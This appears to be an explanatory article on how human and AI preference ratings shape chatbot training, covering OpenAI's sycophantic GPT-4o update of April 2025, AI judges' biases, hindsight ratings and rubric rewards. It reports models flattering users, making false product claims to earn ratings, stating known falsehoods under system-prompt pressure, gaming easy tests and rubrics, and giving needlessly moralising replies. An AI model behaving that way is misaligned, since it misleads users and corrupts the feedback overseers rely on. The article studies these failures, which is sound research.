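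These results come from an extreme case, in which the reward reflected how satisfied customers were before they could have found out that the phone lacked 5G. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with chatbots in 100 different roles, RLHF increased paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language by only 8–10%. Those figures are also less reliable, because it is much harder to judge whether a reply is misleading than whether it claims that a phone has 5G. An AI judge made these decisions, and people asked to do the same agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

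### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported a test, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger, and it wrote them.

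OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply. OpenAI already combined many rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

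Unlike a rater comparing two replies, a user who gives a thumbs-up sees no competing reply that might expose a mistake, and is always the person the reply flatters. This case fits well with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' votes on their own conversations produce more sycophancy.

But the case doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its two posts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

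The update passed most of OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on the standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used the service. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

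This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then tested it by asking whether users approved. The model would pass that test whether it had become more useful or more flattering.

The only warning came from testers who talked to the model at length before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

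OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

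Within days, users noticed the flattery that the A/B test had missed. The votes recorded reactions to one reply at a time, and perhaps a single compliment is pleasant and becomes ridiculous only when people see that everyone gets the same one. The wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would be harder to discover through user complaints, because a reader who believes an invented statistic has no reason to complain.

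After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and honesty, could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. Previously, it had used its tests for invented facts and deception mostly to track progress. The company planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first.

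### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy has probably fallen since then, at least in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have reported on it most, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check of their announcements, Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5.

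A relative reduction doesn't show how much sycophancy is left. If a model is sycophantic in 60% of test conversations, an 80% reduction leaves 12%, but if it starts at 10%, the same reduction leaves 2%. Test conversations may also be harder or easier than real ones. Testing each new generation of models with Cheng and colleagues' requests for advice would give a more independent measure.

The improvement continued in 2026. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. A developer who measured only sycophancy would miss this, because a chatbot that belittled every idea would still score well.

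Progress on related kinds of honesty has been less steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt's instruction to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. This resembles sycophancy because the model puts somebody's wishes above the truth, but businesses usually write the system prompt and users usually don't see it. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 also declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

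Anthropic still uses human rankings. The same system card lists "preference selection" among its crowdworkers' tasks. Sycophancy in its models has therefore fallen while people's choices remained part of their training, although it isn't clear from the published figures which change in training was responsible.

The best evidence about real conversations comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026). An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Neither subject has an agreed set of correct answers, and in a dispute between partners the chatbot usually gets only one partner's account.

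## Ways to make rankings reward correctness

Style control and the penalty for agreement correct scores after people have voted. Developers can also change how answers are judged, by asking raters a different question, giving them more time or better sources, waiting until users know how things turned out, or using a language model or an automatic check instead.

### Asking about correctness separately

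Hosking and colleagues point out that a single overall score hides the trade-offs raters make. Separate questions about correctness, usefulness and tone would at least show why an answer won.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had raters compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on separate criteria. For each pair, a rater decided which answer was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall, and gave a written reason for each choice. This took an average of 12 minutes per pair. In 10% of pairs, the rater preferred different answers on different criteria, which a single vote would have hidden.

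Raters called truthfulness a tie in 72% of pairs, but called overall quality a tie in only 14%, so something other than truthfulness decided the winner in most pairs. That is fine when both answers are true, but a rater who overlooks an error also records a tie. The project left out questions that required expertise or a lot of fact-checking, so we can't tell from it how well the labels work on hard questions. The share of pairs tied on truthfulness also ranged from 28% in Yoruba to 99% in Spanish. The models may have made more mistakes in Yoruba, but raters probably also applied the label differently across languages.

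Developers then need a rule for combining the labels. Under the guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, invented quotations, studies and statistics typically outweigh an answer's good qualities. If both answers contain such errors, the rater should choose "Both Fail" rather than "Tie", which is only for two good answers.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a more formal method for safety data. Software stores labels for each case and applies written rules to turn them into a preference. A second program checks that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case, and lists the combinations of labels that no rule covers. Because the software records how it reached each preference, a developer can trace a bad preference to a wrong label or a bad rule.

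No rule can correct a wrong label, though. Asking raters a separate question about correctness prompts them to consider it, but a confident tone can still bias their answer. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically about factual errors, the workers still missed most of the errors in the study's assertive texts.

### Correctness first, then tone

In the example about cats' eyes, the joke scored 1.05, the plain correct answer 0.85 and the evasion 0. The playful correct answer, which explains the reflective layer and jokes that the cat "comes with high beams", would score 0.93 if it beat the plain correct answer in 52% of votes.

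Suppose raters first label whether each answer correctly answers the question, and then compare tone only among the answers that pass.

| Answer | Score from votes | Rank by votes | Correctly answers the question? | Rank with correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke alone | 1.05 | 1 | No | Fails |
| Correct and playful | 0.93 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Correct and plain | 0.85 | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| Evasion | 0 | 4 | No | Fails |

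A joke can still improve a correct answer's ranking, but it can no longer make up for the lack of a correct answer. The wording of the label matters because the evasion, which contains no false statement, would pass if raters judged only whether an answer was true.

To use this rule in training, a developer could add 2 points to the reward of every answer that passes. Without the bonus, RLHF raised the share of jokes from 20% to 65% when the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 1/β = 0.1. With the bonus, the plain correct answer's reward is 1.80 points higher than the joke's, and the same training practically eliminates the joke.

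The bonus magnifies labelling mistakes just as much. Suppose the chatbot also produces "Cats' eyes make their own light," and the 60% of raters who can't check the explanation label this correct. It passes by majority vote and gets the same 2 points as the true answer. If those raters choose "can't tell" instead, the 40% who know the answer decide, and the false answer fails. This works only if raters realise they don't know.

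Letting only correct replies compete doesn't work when a question has no agreed answer, such as "Is it cruel to keep a cat indoors?" If raters have to label some replies correct, the majority's opinion decides which replies can compete, whereas an ordinary vote would give a minority view some credit. A yes-or-no label also treats a two-page answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that is wrong throughout, so developers have to decide how serious an error must be before an answer fails.

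### Raters with more knowledge, time and evidence

The obvious way to catch more errors is to use better raters. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that experts checked facts more than crowdworkers did and were less attracted to long answers.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how accurately people check facts. They took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's chatbot Gemini and had high-quality raters establish which were accurate. They then asked online workers, selected for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, to research the same sentences. The workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among about five of them was right 80.6%.

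Practice seems to have helped at least as much as voting. In a later round, after workers from the same pool had done more fact-checking, individuals were right 82.7% of the time. So a developer might gain more by keeping the same raters for longer than by collecting extra votes from new ones.

Before that later round, the researchers also tested whether workers did better when software found the evidence for them. On 280 difficult sentences, search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The same help made no significant difference once the workers had more practice.

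Experts have their own tastes, and Findeis and colleagues found that experts favoured long answers nearly as much as other people did. Experts may also misjudge what the user wanted. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Separating the two roles could reduce sycophancy, but it is hard to keep a conversation going when somebody else has to choose each reply.

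When human raters consult a language model, its mistakes can enter the data as human preferences. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models, cover raters' use of both web search and language models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project allowed searching but banned language models.

### Judging after the consequences

Even an expert may not know whether advice will turn out well. In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to predict the results of the advice, and a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the rater too optimistic, as the shop assistant did when it falsely promised 5G. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest asking for the rating later.

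In their method, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. For example, the customer buys a television and discovers that it lacks the 8K resolution they needed. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. Because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, exaggerating doesn't raise the chatbot's rating. The researchers argue that this holds even when the simulator makes mistakes, provided the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

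Researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger Llama model played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. Then 200 people tried the shopping task with either a model trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given in hindsight.

The researchers scored each decision by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

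| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A leaderboard based on immediate satisfaction would have called the two models equal. The difference appeared only when customers learned what they had bought.

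The shop is an ideal case because every false promise is soon exposed and nobody is spending their own money. Someone who believes that cats' eyes make light may never be harmed by the belief, so there is no outcome to show the rater. Investments and medical treatments do have outcomes, but these may take years and depend partly on luck. Raters could then punish good advice that happened to turn out badly and reward reckless advice that happened to work.

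A simulator can also make the same factual errors as the chatbot. If both wrongly predict that a useless remedy works, the simulated patient will recover and the rater will approve the chatbot's advice. Hindsight simulation removes an incentive to mislead the user, but it doesn't supply facts missing from both models.

### AI judges and their explanations

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, and some detect errors that people miss. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that severe errors affected GPT-4-Turbo's choices more than Arena users' choices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that AI essay graders penalise minor errors that people discount.

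But a judge can notice an error and still reward the answer. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 gave answers with several minor factual errors an Elo score of 1206, compared with 1096 for short, correct ones, which predicts that the answers with errors would win 65% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) found that leading models of the time had trouble detecting subtle factual errors planted in Korean answers.

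Jain and colleagues built a judge that split a sentence into claims, searched the web for each, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the judge's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

This judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. So the researchers gave those sentences to the workers and kept the AI judge's verdict for the rest. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers also received search results and quotations. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little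 smaller.

How much an AI-written critique helps a rater depends on whether the critique is right. Workers who saw an AI judge's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the judge was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the judge was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers. Search results and quotations alone helped less when the judge was right (79.3%) but did no harm when it was wrong. After practice, workers were less accurate with the full version, which included the verdict and a confidence score, than with no help.

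Fluent explanations make these mistakes hard to spot. Mikhailov and colleagues took verdicts where AI judges disagreed with the human label and showed people only the judges' explanations. Readers could work out the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%, so an explanation that fits its verdict is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

AI judges have biases too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. When two answers had the same content but one had headings, lists or bold type, four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted one. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73–97% of the time. Llama 3.3 preferred longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

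The order of the answers hardly mattered in Soumik's tests. Mikhailov and colleagues found that twelve judges, on average, preferred the first answer, but this preference came from the weaker judges. Ten of the twelve chose longer answers more often than people did. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found a similar bias in the newer GPT-5.1, which preferred OpenAI's answers 12 percentage points more often than people did.

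Soumik had each AI judge reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts differed, Soumik counted the result as a tie. These precautions raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But agreement with people is a questionable target when the aim is to correct people's mistakes, because a judge that favoured confident errors as raters do would also score well.

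Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, when one of the five best judges disagreed with the human label, another did too 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. A majority vote of the five was no better than the best single judge.

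Leading developers combine human and AI judgements. Jain and colleagues write that AI raters are still trained with human input and are evaluated using human judgements. Anthropic's crowdworkers still choose between answers, and OpenAI has described combining many rewards, including some for correctness. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models.

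### Automatic checks and written rubrics

Some answers can be checked automatically, so tone and flattery can't influence the result. Lambert describes building preference pairs this way in mathematics, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. A program can also check whether every sentence of a poem starts with "g", when a user has asked for that.

However, an automatic check covers only what its designer thought of. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write incorrect programs that still passed two easy tests. A check of the final answer also accepts a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes written criteria that penalise such reasoning. It also reports that using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and written criteria for open-ended ones worked better than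 using either alone.

A list of such criteria is called a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets and then calculate

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Scoring answers on a single criterion, "matches the known answer", is an ordinary automatic check. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, avoiding common mistakes ("pitfalls") 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

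A rubric for the question about cats' eyes might have three criteria: the answer mentions the reflective layer (essential), doesn't claim that cats can see in total darkness (pitfall), and sounds friendly (optional). Their weights add up to 2.2. The plain correct answer meets the first two and scores 1.9 / 2.2, or 0.86. The joke meets the last two and scores 0.55, and the evasion meets only the second and scores 0.41.

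The correct answer wins, but the evasion still scores 0.41 without answering the question. The weights also don't guarantee that correctness takes priority, because four optional criteria are together worth 1.2, more than one essential criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. They trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 health conversations that weren't in its training data. It scored 23.9% when an AI judge had marked its training answers from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used the rubric to give one overall mark. Giving one overall mark worked better than adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met.

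Rubrics written without a reference answer lowered the score to 32.0%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Using a rubric therefore still requires expertise, because a person or a reliable source has to supply the right answer before the judge can look for it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied how a chatbot can exploit a rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They looked at criteria that the training judge began to credit as training went on, and counted a new credit as wrong if three stronger models all marked the criterion as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim the answer had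 only implied.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score the health conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from exploiting the judge. But their models also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where this explanation is less likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that using a stronger judge in training reduced the problem but did not solve it. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

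The rubrics probably caused this by rewarding additions. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence comes from AI judges, but many of them tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is more convincing.

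Rubrics can bring back some of the habits they are meant to prevent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and padding among the ways models exploit rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults and updating rubrics as the model changes.

### Where preferences are the right measure

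For many requests, developers should measure what users prefer. No expert knows better than the person giving a wedding toast whether it suits the couple. If users like warm replies or silly jokes, an expert who marks these down as padding is only imposing a different taste. Users also know which of two correct explanations was easier for them to follow.

AI judges are a poor replacement for people on such questions. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three recent models with human raters after removing questions that had objectively correct answers. The models agreed with the raters about 70% of the time. All three models favoured replies about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. On academic advice, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal replies than Reddit users did. Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges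 favoured related models most when assessing naturalness and overall quality, where there is no fact to check.

GPT-5.1's verdicts on Reddit's academic and legal advice agreed with users' votes about 30% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't prove that the verdicts were bad, because popular legal advice can be wrong. Users also rated automated posts that pointed to outside resources highly, so the votes don't only measure which advice they liked best.

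The argument for ranking answers by user preference applies to matters of taste and tone, but not to questions of fact, such as whether a medicine is safe. Personal advice involves both. Users can say whether a reply comforted them, but they are not the best judges of whether they treated someone else badly.

Even on matters of taste, one ranking can't satisfy everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI system. About 15% mentioned whether it should behave like a human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Others attached conditions, such as never sounding human unless asked. A chatbot trained on the average vote would give everyone the majority's choice, but an adjustable tone could suit both groups.

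### Do votes express stable wishes?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters always have a preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Some raters in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets judged the same or very similar material more than once, and their ratings were sometimes inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' replies, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's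 safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

The less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so collecting more votes wouldn't cancel out their effect. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater can be consistently wrong, for instance by always believing that cats' eyes make light. Some of the pattern may also come from the scale, since someone who gives almost every prompt 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

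Their evidence also comes from numerical ratings, and raters may be more consistent when choosing the better of two answers. The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They recommend showing raters a few items twice, perhaps with different wording or in a different order. If the verdicts change, the developer should improve the question or give those votes less weight before training on them.

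People's stated wishes can also be hard to interpret. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, truthfulness was by far the most common request, but only 49% of people made it, and they meant different things by it. Most simply asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular or politically incorrect views. Many asked the AI to admit when it was unsure.

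Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that chatbots keep inventing facts because current methods fail to identify what people want. That may be part of the reason, but people who want the truth can still vote for a false answer they believe. The participants' written requests were also brief first thoughts in a longer survey, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

These definitions of truthfulness all lead to the same answer for a question about cats' eyes, but they can lead to different answers for a question about whether a tax cut will work. A rater who trusts expert consensus and one who wants every side represented could label different replies truthful. Developers who ask for a separate correctness label therefore have to tell raters which definition to use, or let them mark the question as having no agreed answer.
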